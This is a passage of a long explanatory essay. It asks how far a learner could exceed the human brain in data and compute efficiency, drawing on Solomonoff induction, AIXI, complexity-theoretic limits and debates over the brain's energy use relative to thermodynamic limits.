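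So any preference for general relativity would have to come from the prior. Solomonoff induction gives every program some weight, so in one sense Yudkowsky's claim is true before the first frame arrives, but the amount of weight matters. The rule "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate" fits three frames as well as general relativity does. If its program is 1,000 bits shorter, it starts with 2^1000 times the weight, and the apple's motion does not reduce that advantage.

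Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a program has to account for the apple as well as its fall. Apples need chemistry, which they say a purely Newtonian world would not support, so the shortest program that produces the frames might be the real laws of physics plus directions for locating the camera. titotal answers that pictures of apples don't need real physics. The apple and grass in titotal's post are computer graphics, and the code that made them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. This proves that a program can produce such pictures without real physics, but not that it would be shorter than one that includes it. Nobody can calculate the lengths, so Solomonoff's theory doesn't settle the argument.

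Yudkowsky's more general claim, that people use only a tiny part of the information from their senses, could be right even if the apple is a bad example. But he supports it with a story about what a civilization might do, and doesn't measure how much of that information people miss.

### The choice of reference machine

With only three frames of data, the predictions depend heavily on the reference machine. In the earlier example, "all 1s" took 3 bits and "1, 1, 0 repeating" took 6. A different machine could reverse these lengths, and neither machine is the correct one. With the lengths reversed, the predictor would give 87% to a 0 after two 1s, instead of to a 1.

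The standard reply is that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing machines changes every description length by at most the length of that program. A 10,000-bit translation program is negligible next to a description of a billion bits, but it is ten times as long as a description of 1,000 bits. Hutter accepts that predictions for strings shorter than the translation program can be arbitrary. To avoid this, he proposes giving the predictor all existing scientific knowledge first, so that the string is no longer short.

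That would work well for a forecaster, but it weakens the case for extreme data efficiency, because the predictor would start with centuries of other people's observations. Sterkenburg adds that the limit holds only for two machines chosen in advance. For any particular string, someone can pick two machines whose probabilities for it differ by as large a factor as they like. Researchers have looked for a uniquely natural machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that the most notable attempt ranked machines by how easily they imitate one another, and that it failed because no stable ranking exists.

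### From prediction to action

In 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor into AIXI, a learner that also acts. At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that simulate whole environments, including how they respond to each action, and shorter programs again get more weight. AIXI averages over all of these programs and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, usually counting distant rewards for less.

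The choice of machine matters far more for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, so the effect of a bad prior fades, but AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a large weight to the hypothesis that any departure from a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings enough reward, AIXI sticks to it and never finds out that the hypothesis is false. If the task is to guess bits, AIXI can get stuck on a routine that is right a third of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin.

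The machine need not be very strange, either. If "tolerably well" means more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, any program for an ordinary machine will run on the bad one with at most 10 extra bits. Leike and Hutter conclude that no guarantee like the one for prediction can hold for AIXI on every machine. Forcing the agent to explore helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends this. But Leike and Hutter point out that one method with a proven guarantee requires the agent to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

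People face a milder version of the problem whenever the data they need don't exist yet. To measure the attraction between ordinary objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. titotal accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same information, but argues that it couldn't do so without the experiments. A better learner would probably choose more revealing experiments and need fewer of them. Solomonoff's theorem can't be used to work out how many fewer, because it takes the stream of data as given.

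### What an unreachable ideal can show

The most common objection to Solomonoff induction is that no computer can run it. Some programs run forever without producing any output, and no general method can identify them all in advance. A cleverer design cannot avoid the problem, because an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, described by Sterkenburg, applies to any predictor a computer can run. The argument constructs a string by calculating the predictor's probabilities at each step and writing down the less probable bit. The predictor never learns the string's rule, even though the rule is simple.

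Defenders answer, as Solomonoff did, that the ideal is a gold standard for real systems to approximate. Sterkenburg finds this almost empty, because for any real predictor someone could choose a reference machine that makes that predictor count as an approximation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two of the usual defences are incompatible: that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, and that real systems can approximate the ideal. The reason is that no computable approximation has the ideal's long-run behaviour.

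These are good objections to using Solomonoff induction as a recipe, but it may still set a limit on how well other learners can predict, even though no one can build it. The log-loss proof works for any computable predictor as well as for the true process. On any string, the ideal learner's total log loss exceeds the predictor's by at most the length of the predictor's program. Suppose a newborn's brain, with all its inherited priors, could be written as a program of 1e9 bits. Averaged over 32 years, the ideal learner's predictions of everything that person sensed would then be worse than the brain's by at most one bit per second.

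That is a small handicap compared with the amount of data from the senses, although those few bits could be the ones that matter most, such as what people mean when they speak. The theorem also sets no minimum on how much better than the brain the ideal learner would be. It could need many orders of magnitude less data, or only a little less if inherited priors already supply most of what a person needs. Finding out which requires measuring actual learners.

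Solomonoff's theory does not account for compute efficiency. A program's weight depends only on its length, so one that finishes in a second gets the same weight as an equally long one that takes a trillion years. There are about 1e301 possible programs of 1,000 bits, and spending a single operation on each would take 1e277 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, which the central estimate puts at 1e24 FLOP.

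## What limits a learner with finite computation

A real learner has to ration its computation. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to do this for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives a program of n bits a 2^-n share of the running time, and checks each program's answer until it finds a right one.

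If some n-bit program solves the problem in T steps, including the check, Levin search needs at most about 2^n × T steps. The factor 2^n depends on the program and stays the same however large the problem gets. Computer scientists often compare algorithms by how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors like this one. By that standard, no algorithm is faster than Levin search on these problems.

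The constant factor makes the search impractical. A 100-bit program is about as long as a 12-letter word, but finding it could take 2^100, or about 1.3e30, times as long as running it. If the program takes one second, the search could take 4e22 years on the same computer. Even if the program needed only one operation, the search could use about a million times the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime.

Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) also covers problems whose answers are hard to check. One part of his algorithm searches all possible proofs for any showing that a program always gives the right answer within a stated time. Another part finds which of those programs has the lowest time limit for the given input, and a third runs it. On large enough inputs, the algorithm takes about five times the best such program's time limit, provided that limit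 is quick to calculate.

That factor of five leaves out the search for the proof, which adds a fixed number of steps. A proof about a 100-bit program has to contain the program, so it is longer than 100 bits, and finding it takes more than 2^100 steps. Finding a 1,000-bit proof, which is only 125 characters, would take at least 10^301 steps.

Both methods would run much faster in a programming language that suited the problem. If the 100-bit program took only 30 bits in another language, Levin's factor would fall from 1e30 to 1e9. Choosing the language amounts to choosing a prior, so a good prior saves computation as well as data.

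### Why "no free lunch" doesn't protect the brain

David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem for learning seems to rule out better priors. It applies when the sets of inputs and labels are finite and every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely. Each learner sees the correct labels for some of the inputs. Averaged over all the labellings, every learner then has the same expected error rate on the remaining inputs, which is 50% when there are two labels.

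Suppose a street has three houses, each with a red or a blue door, and two learners have seen the first two doors. One guesses that the third door matches the second, and the other guesses that it doesn't. If all eight ways to paint the street are equally likely, each learner is right half the time, because the third door matches the second in four of them. On a street of 100 houses, even after 99 red doors, the last door is as likely to be blue as red, because only two of the equally likely streets start with 99 red doors, one ending in red and the other in blue.

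The theorem assumes that every labelling is equally likely, which isn't true of real streets or of much else. Under that assumption, the labels would almost certainly have no pattern, since fewer than one labelling in 1,000 has a description even 10 bits shorter than the full list of labels. The brain would then have a 50% error rate, like every other learner. People plainly do better than that, so the assumption fails in the world where brains learn. When some labellings are likelier than others, some learners can suit the world better than others. The brain may be among the best of them, but the theorem is no evidence that it is. A learner that beat the brain in this world would have to do worse in some other imaginable world, but that wouldn't make it perform any worse in this one.

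### Enough data, too little computation

A learner with a suitable prior and plenty of data can still fail for lack of computation. The standard example is learning parity with noise. Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches and a lamp that is on when an odd number of the switches in a secret subset are on. The learner sees random switch settings, each with the state of the lamp, and has to work out which switches affect the lamp.

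Without noise, this is easy. Each example is an equation about the secret switches, and slightly more than 1,000 examples are enough to find them all. Gaussian elimination, the method schoolchildren use to solve simultaneous equations, takes about 1,000^3, or a billion, steps. According to *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015), the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of switches.

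Suppose that a random tenth of the lamp readings are wrong. With 3,000 examples, the right set of switches is still easy to recognize, because it disagrees with about 300 readings and a wrong set disagrees with about 1,500. But checking every possible set would take too long, since there are 2^1000 of them, or about 1e301. It would be quicker to pick 1,000 of the examples at random, hope that none is wrong, and solve them as before, but that works only about once in 2e56 attempts. Gaussian elimination fails on the full data because it adds equations together, so the errors accumulate.

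Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman describe a better method in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. It finds pairs of examples that match on a block of switches and adds them, which cancels the block. After a few rounds the sums involve very few switches, so the learner needs only a few additions to isolate each one. But each round makes the readings less reliable. If single readings are wrong 10% of the time, sums of two are wrong 18% of the time and sums of eight 42%. The learner therefore needs a huge number of examples to detect the remaining signal. For n switches, the method needs about 2^(n/log n) examples and about as many steps, with an unspecified constant in the exponent. For 1,000 switches that is very roughly 1e30.

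With unlimited computation, 3,000 examples are enough, but the best-known shortcut needs something like 1e30. Vadim Lyubashevsky later found a method that needs only slightly more than n examples but takes longer. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) still lists the original method's running time as the best known.

This limits what we can infer about real learners from the Solomonoff ideal. No machine may be able to match some of its data efficiency, because extracting everything the data contain would take too long. But the limit applies to the best possible learner as well as to the brain, and people are also bad at noisy parity, so we can't infer from it how far apart the two are on the things people actually learn. Those things differ from noisy parity, since a child learning to talk doesn't have to find a rule that someone has hidden among 1e301 equally likely alternatives.

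### Limits that rest on unproved assumptions

Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard for every learner. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) describes finding a faster algorithm and proving that none exists as open challenges. There is a proof for learners that use only averages over many examples, such as how often the lamp is on when switch 7 is on. These learners need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, according to *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024). Ordinary neural network training is roughly of this kind, but the method of Blum and his colleagues isn't, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

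A general proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is easy to solve. "Easy" means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^3. Checking a proposed set of switches against the examples is easy, so if P equals NP, finding the set is easy too. On 3 December 2026, complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the question as still open in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. He points out that even if P equals NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use.

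Researchers derive other limits by assuming, without proof, that certain problems are hard. Some of these assumptions come from cryptography. A good cipher produces output that looks random to anyone without the key, so a learner that could quickly learn any rule a computer can quickly apply could also break ciphers. Other limits relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which AI refuted in October 2026.

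| Claimed limit | Assumption behind it | Assumption's status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning some simple neural units from unreliable labels is hard | Noisy parity is hard (cryptographic) | Unproved, still standing |
| Learning to act can take far more computation than learning to predict | A version of the same assumption | Unproved, still standing |
| Finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network takes exponential time | ETH | False |
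| Language models' exact "attention" step, which compares every word with every other, takes time proportional to the square of the text's length | Strong ETH | False |

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination of 100 variables takes 1.3e30 attempts. The best known method in August 2026 took about 1.307^n steps for n variables, or 4e11 for 100 variables, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs exponentially many steps, at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Under the strong version (SETH), as the conditions are allowed to involve more variables, even the best possible method needs close to as many steps as trying every combination.

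OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems each found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than n. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the limits derived from ETH are no longer supported by it but may still be true. He adds that the new algorithm does not speed up many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because rewriting them as 3-SAT takes too many variables. The same is true of noisy parity, since a direct translation of the 1,000-switch puzzle would need more than a million variables.

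The refutation has no practical use so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

The evidence for such a limit can be weak. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and two similar conjectures. His reasons for all three were that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one, and that he personally doubted one existed. All three were disproved within about a month. One conjecture was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n^2 steps, and AI reduced this to n^1.9992. For a list of a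 billion numbers, that would save less than 2% even if the new method had no extra overhead.

Cryptographic assumptions can fail too. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for problems that underlie some of the main encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, but the algorithm is too slow to use.

Some computational limits are real. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, takes n^3 steps by the obvious method. The lowest known exponent fell to 2.376 by 1990 and then barely moved for more than 30 years, as Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can do better. Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix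 Mult* (2026) that this outcome had never occurred to him. The long pause after 1990 was a poor guide to where the limit was, so researchers' failure so far to find a much better learning algorithm should also be treated cautiously as evidence of a limit.

### Cannell's counting argument

Cannell argues for a limit on learning that doesn't depend on any of these conjectures. Learning is a search for a model that fits the data, and testing a model takes at least one operation, so a learner with N operations can test at most about N models. If good models are scattered evenly among the bad ones, then however clever the learner is, it can expect to find a model only about as good as the best of N chosen at random. Cannell thinks brains and deep networks (neural networks with many layers) already search at about this rate. If so, a better algorithm couldn't search at a rate that grows faster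 with computation than theirs.

The argument depends on a learner testing models separately, which isn't necessary in the noiseless switch puzzle. Gaussian elimination finds the right set among 1e301 in about 1e9 steps, because each equation rules out half of the remaining sets at once. Deep networks don't test models one at a time either. In a network with a billion parameters, one backward pass computes how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. This takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards, whereas trying the changes one by one would take a billion runs.

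Cannell could reply that such shortcuts are fragile, since a few wrong lamp readings are enough to make Gaussian elimination fail, and real data contain many errors. That is reasonable, but the limit then depends on how much usable structure the world has, which we can't measure by counting operations.

The assumption that good models are evenly scattered is weaker still, because good models tend to have other good models nearby. If they were evenly scattered, having a fairly good model would not help a learner find a better one, and training a network by small adjustments would fail. If a learner had a better prior about where to look, which made good models 1,000 times more common among those it tried, it would need about a thousandth as many tests to find one.

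Even if both assumptions held, the argument would only be about growth rates. A learner that needs a million operations to test each model has the same growth rate as one that needs ten, but it needs 100,000 times as much computation to get equally far. Levin search has the best possible growth rate, but its constant factor is so large that it is useless in practice. Cannell acknowledges in *Brain Efficiency* that comparing the brain with the best possible is much harder for the size and number of steps of its circuits than for its energy use. The improvement of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude that Davidson and his colleagues propose could fit within the constant factor that Cannell's argument ignores.

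## The brain's energy use measured against physical limits

Erasing information, one kind of computing step, requires a minimum amount of energy under the laws of physics. Several researchers have compared the brain's energy use with this minimum. Their estimates range from 1.3 times this minimum to 100 million times, mainly because they disagree about what the brain computes.

### The least heat from erasing a bit

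In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit always releases heat. Picture a box containing a single gas molecule, which stands for a 1 when it is in the right half and a 0 when it is in the left. Erasing the bit means making it 0 whatever it was before. One way is to let the molecule wander through the whole box, then push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps striking the piston, so pushing takes work. A one-molecule gas at temperature T in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Adding up the work while the volume halves gives:

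work = kT × ln(V ÷ ½V) = kT ln 2

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which hasn't changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. If the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the second law of thermodynamics rules out any cheaper method. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this minimum, known as the Landauer limit, is:

1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules

*Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the first measurement of the heat released by erasing data, in which physicists tracked a tiny bead as it flipped between two wells created by a laser.

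The limit applies only to erasing information, which brains and ordinary chips do all the time. A computer that never erased information could in principle use less energy. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces research on such reversible computing back to Charles Bennett's work in 1973.

### Where the 20 watts go

Erasing a bit takes at least 3e-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. Carlsmith's rough ceiling of 7e21 FLOP/s comes from this figure. Spikes cross synapses in the brain roughly 1e14 to 1e15 times a second, so the brain has enough energy to erase 7 million to 70 million bits each time.

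According to *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), synapses use most of the cortex's energy, often 90% or more. Dividing the primate cortex's energy use by its number of synapses gives an average of 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP per synapse per second. ATP carries energy around cells, and each molecule supplies about 8e-20 joules, so an average synapse uses enough energy each second to erase 4 to 8 million bits. If it passes on between one spike a second and one every ten seconds, the energy per transmitted spike is close to the figure for the whole brain.

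The brain uses most of this energy whatever the person is doing. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports an analysis by Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain busy with a task uses only 5% more energy than a resting one, or about one extra watt. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a particular thought uses, and researchers have compared very different shares of the total with the limit.

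### Four answers, eight orders of magnitude apart

The brain uses millions of times more energy than physics requires if each synaptic event is equivalent to erasing one bit, but it is close to the physical limit if each event is equivalent to erasing millions of bits.

Yudkowsky thinks the brain is far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote that neurons and synapses are 500,000 times further from that limit than ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be nearly 100% efficient. He argues, in a passage Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, that brains have to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can fire again. He doesn't define a computation there. Half a million times the Landauer limit is enough energy to pump about 50,000 sodium ions, so his figure is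 reasonable if moving that many ions does about one bit's worth of useful work.

In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation, which they define as each neuron adding up its inputs before it fires, and 3.5 watts for communication between neurons. They measured computation by how much information a neuron gains from its inputs, and found that it uses about 1e8 times the minimum energy physically required.

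Cannell and Ma and Guo put the brain much closer to the limit.

| Estimate | Energy counted | What counts as computation | Distance from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Guo | 3 watts | 6.24e18 FLOP/s | 1.3 times |
| *Brain Efficiency* | 10 watts | 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications a second, plus the signals between them | About 10 times |
| Yudkowsky | Not given | Not given | 500,000 times |
| Levy and Calvert | 0.1 watts | Information each neuron gains from its inputs | 1e8 times |

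The minimum also differs. Cannell's is for a conventional computer of the brain's size, and he thinks that is well above the Landauer limit.

The top and bottom rows differ mostly because the researchers make different estimates of how much information the brain handles. Levy and Calvert's figures imply about 3e11 bits a second for the whole cortex, or roughly 20 per neuron. Ma and Guo's imply 8e20, more than a billion times as many. Ma and Guo also count 30 times as much energy, which narrows the gap to about eight orders of magnitude.

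### How Ma and Guo reach 79%

Ma and Guo reason that each new input switches a group of neurons to a new pattern of electrical activity, which erases the old one. They calculate that this erasing takes at least 2.37 watts. That is also the minimum power needed for 6.24e18 FLOP/s if each operation erased 128 bits, enough to hold two high-precision numbers. They compare this with an older estimate that the brain uses 3 watts for computing and communicating, of which 2.37 watts is 79%.

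The percentage is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of FLOP/s. With Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.0004 watts and an efficiency of about 0.01%. Ma and Guo's own alternative estimate of 1.72e18 FLOP/s would also lower the efficiency, to 22%.

The higher figure is probably too high. Ma and Guo describe it as a maximum, and they accept that their model brain isn't well suited to floating-point arithmetic. They measure information by counting the distinct patterns a group of neurons can produce, and that count depends on the precision used to time the spikes. One of their comparisons with digital memory uses the Planck time, 5e-44 seconds, although a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second and no cell could detect differences that small. Their estimate of the brain's storage, 7.48e18 bytes, works out at about 140,000 bits per synapse,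 while the hippocampal measurements Cannell cites suggest about 5.

Ma and Guo take the closeness of their maximum estimate, 2.37 watts, to the physical limit of 3 watts as a sign that their model is right. But a maximum estimate this close to the limit may be much too high, and doubling it would exceed what is physically possible for the brain.

### Cannell's case for a stricter limit

Cannell argues that no conventional computer can get near the Landauer limit, because it needs reliable bits and wires to carry them, and the brain also needs synapses that work with graded signals. His argument doesn't depend on such a large estimate of how much the brain computes.

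Cannell bases his estimate on how reliably a bit can be stored. If an energy barrier of height E holds a bit in place, random thermal motion can carry it over the barrier with a probability of roughly e^(-E/kT). At the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the bit is useless. Raising the barrier to 1 electronvolt (eV), about 50 times the Landauer limit, reduces the probability to about 1e-17. Ordinary devices dissipate the barrier energy whenever they change a bit, so Cannell uses 0.1 to 1 eV as the realistic energy per bit change.

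The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that physics doesn't require a device to waste this energy. A follow-up post described a device that avoids the waste by lowering the barrier, then slowly raising the energy of the unwanted state. The particle then has time to drift into the other state before the device has used much energy lifting it. Cannell objected that moving the barrier reliably must itself use energy. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves exactly the same way each time, so moving it creates no new information to erase.

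Mike Frank, a reversible-computing researcher whose work both of them had cited, commented on *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. He agreed such methods can in theory get closer to the minimum, but said they generally take longer and most analyses ignore the energy needed to control them. The extra time would matter less for a brain, whose signals last about a millisecond, than for a chip that switches a billion times a second. Cannell's figure is therefore better understood as a description of ordinary engineering than as a law of physics.

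### The cable that broke the wire limit

Cannell's argument about wires has held up less well. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit from its neighbour and erases its previous one. If each tile uses 0.1 to 1 eV to do this, sending a bit one millimetre takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules). The wires in real chips use about that much, which seemed to confirm the model. His inputs for the brain amount to about a million kilometres of wiring carrying an average of 10 bits a second, which would need 0.1 to 1 watts.

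In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes objected that moving information requires no minimum amount of energy. For example, all the data stored on Earth travels around the sun every year using almost no energy. He also rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles that each hold a bit. When the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises, the voltage along the whole wire rises almost at once, so the wire never holds a row of separate bits that would need to be erased.

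Ege Erdil, another participant, suggested a test. If the limit were real, no cable could beat it, so someone should calculate the heat lost in a real one. Erdil had an Ethernet cable in mind and doubted that it would break the limit. A commenter called spxtr did the calculation for a coaxial cable, the kind that carries radio signals. With 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz going into 100 metres of cable, about 0.9 watts turns into heat on the way. The signal that comes out is still strong enough, compared with thermal noise, to carry up to 160 billion bits a second:

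0.9 watts ÷ 1.6e11 bits per second ÷ 100,000 millimetres ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

This is less than a hundredth of the low end of Cannell's range. A real receiver would recover fewer bits, but even if it recovered only a tenth as many, the loss would still be far below 10 femtojoules. spxtr concluded that chips lose as much energy as they do because of engineering constraints, not a theoretical minimum.

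Byrnes explains how Cannell's model could match real chips and still be wrong. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts could carry a bit down a wire. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so using the transistor's voltage for the wires wastes close to a million times more energy than necessary. Chipmakers accept this because it is much easier than putting billions of tiny voltage converters on a chip or inventing a switch that works at a lower voltage. Byrnes thinks several such inventions are physically possible, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

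None of this shows that a brain could be wired to use less energy. The coaxial cable is nearly 3 centimetres thick, and nerve fibres are thin tubes of salty fluid whose membranes have to pump ions along their whole length. But a machine built from other materials would not have to pump ions.

### What a synapse's molecules achieve

Cannell last estimates the minimum energy that synapses need. A graded signal made of N particles fluctuates randomly by about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels, or 8 bits, takes about 256², or 65,000 particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At roughly 0.1 eV per particle, 1e14 to 1e15 synaptic events a second would need about 0.1 to 1 watts. Adding the energy for the wires brings the minimum to between 0.2 and 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts that Cannell assumes the brain uses.

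In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky called this conclusion absurd. A synapse releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules to pass on a single spike and then has to take them back up, and thousands of ions flow through membranes and have to be pumped back. He couldn't see how this process could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that using so many molecules and ions makes the signal precise. He added that a synapse also stores and adjusts its weight, and that a digital circuit doing the same work would need at least 10,000 to 100,000 transistors.

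This answers the claim that the extra molecules must be waste, but the estimate depends heavily on how precise a synapse must be. Each additional bit of precision quadruples the number of particles needed. At 5 bits, the precision Cannell cites for the hippocampus, about 1,000 particles would be enough, and the minimum energy would be 64 times lower. Cannell expects the average to fall by less, because the most precise synapses use most of the energy.

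DaemonicSigil also pointed out that nothing in physics requires a multiplication to use graded signals. Discarding two 8-bit numbers requires only about 0.3 eV, while Cannell's estimate for multiplying them is about 6,000 eV. DaemonicSigil's figure is an unrealistic target for a practical device because it leaves out the intermediate results that an ordinary digital multiplier also discards. But it is much closer to what "thermodynamic limit" normally means.

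Cannell accepted part of this. He said he had always meant the limit to apply to conventional computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

### What remained after the prize

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had offered the prize because he found Cannell's analysis impressive but couldn't tell whether it was correct. Cannell added to the money. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes. As a layman, he rewarded new technical arguments without claiming to judge who was right. He had once been sympathetic enough to give a talk on Cannell's ideas, but he was now much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still considered many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important.

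*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that a chip may use 20 femtojoules to add two numbers and about 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory. The brain avoids most of that energy use by keeping its memory in the synapses. Even so, Levy and Calvert found that communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation, which suggests that it remains the brain's largest use of energy.

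Cannell's explanation of why the brain is slow also holds up fairly well. Energy use rises with the number of operations per second, so a machine with the brain's design that needed 10 watts at the brain's speed would need about 10 kilowatts to run 1,000 times faster. To run that fast on 10 watts, the machine would have to be much smaller. For a learner that has to store decades of experience, a large, slow memory may be a better use of the energy than a small, fast one.

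Cannell's argument about heat is weaker. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, with the same power output, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. The calculation assumes that heat escapes only by radiation. One commenter objected that blood cools the brain by direct contact and that a machine could use a much colder liquid. Cannell replied that he had meant only the temperature without active cooling, and that the heat argument wasn't one of his main claims.

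The brain is a very energy-efficient design for a slow machine made of cells, and engineers would struggle to beat it by a large factor with the kinds of parts they now use. But thermodynamics does not rule out a much better machine.

### From energy to algorithms

Even a perfectly efficient device can run a wasteful algorithm. To sort a million names, a program that compares every pair makes 500 billion comparisons, while a faster method needs about 20 million. On the same chip, the faster method uses roughly 25,000 times less energy, although the chip is no closer to the Landauer limit. If the brain's learning algorithm were similarly wasteful, measuring the joules used per synaptic event would not reveal it.

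A commenter on the prize announcement pointed out that simulating a box of gas might take 1e15 FLOP/s, but the gas isn't necessarily doing 1e15 FLOP/s of useful computation. Cannell replied that people count a GPU's operations the same way, even when many of them are multiplications by zero. That is a fair way to rate hardware, and he agreed that it is a question about software how many of those operations intelligence needs.

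Cannell and Yudkowsky nevertheless treat the brain's energy efficiency as evidence about its algorithm. Yudkowsky cites the half-million figure as a sign that biology is "simply not that efficient". Cannell argues that evolution optimized the brain's hardware and had just as long to optimize its learning, though he calls his case about software "softer and less quantitative".

Natural selection had a reason to favour algorithms that achieved the same results with fewer synaptic events, because food was often scarce and the brain needs energy constantly. A change that cut the brain's energy use by a quarter would save about 100 kilocalories a day, roughly what a banana provides. Engineers have much less reason to save energy. Byrnes points out that an AI using 1,000 times as much power as a human brain would still cost less per hour in electricity than his local minimum wage.

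Pressure to save energy can conflict with pressure to learn well. If a brain could learn more from each experience by doing ten times as much processing, the extra energy use might hurt a hungry animal more than the extra learning helped it. A machine with cheap power could still use that method.

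## Noise, duplication and the cost of learning in neural tissue

A machine could have advantages over living cells besides cheap power. Synapses often fail to pass a signal on, one part of the brain can't copy what another part has learned, and storing a memory takes a surprising amount of energy. If much of the brain's activity is devoted to coping with these problems, a learner made of better parts could do without that activity.

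### How a synapse fails

When a spike reaches the end of a nerve fibre, the change in voltage opens channels in the membrane, and calcium flows in. The calcium can make a vesicle, a tiny bubble of transmitter molecules, fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. The molecules drift across and attach to receptors on the receiving neuron. The receptors let ions in, which shifts the neuron's voltage slightly.

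Chance affects nearly every step of synaptic transmission. The numbers of channels that open and receptors that respond both vary, but the biggest uncertainty is usually whether a vesicle fuses at all. In the rodent hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories, most measured release probabilities are about 10% to 50% per spike. Some synapses elsewhere are much more reliable.

Averaging reduces the error, but slowly. Suppose the release probability is 25% and n synapses carry the same signal. On average a quarter of them release transmitter, but the number varies from spike to spike. As a share of the average, the typical error is:

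√(0.75 ÷ (0.25 × n)) = √(3/n)

The error is 100% with 3 synapses, 10% with 300 and 1% with 30,000. Because the error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of synapses, ten times the precision takes 100 times as many synapses and roughly 100 times the energy. A digital machine can get the same improvement by adding three or four bits to each number.

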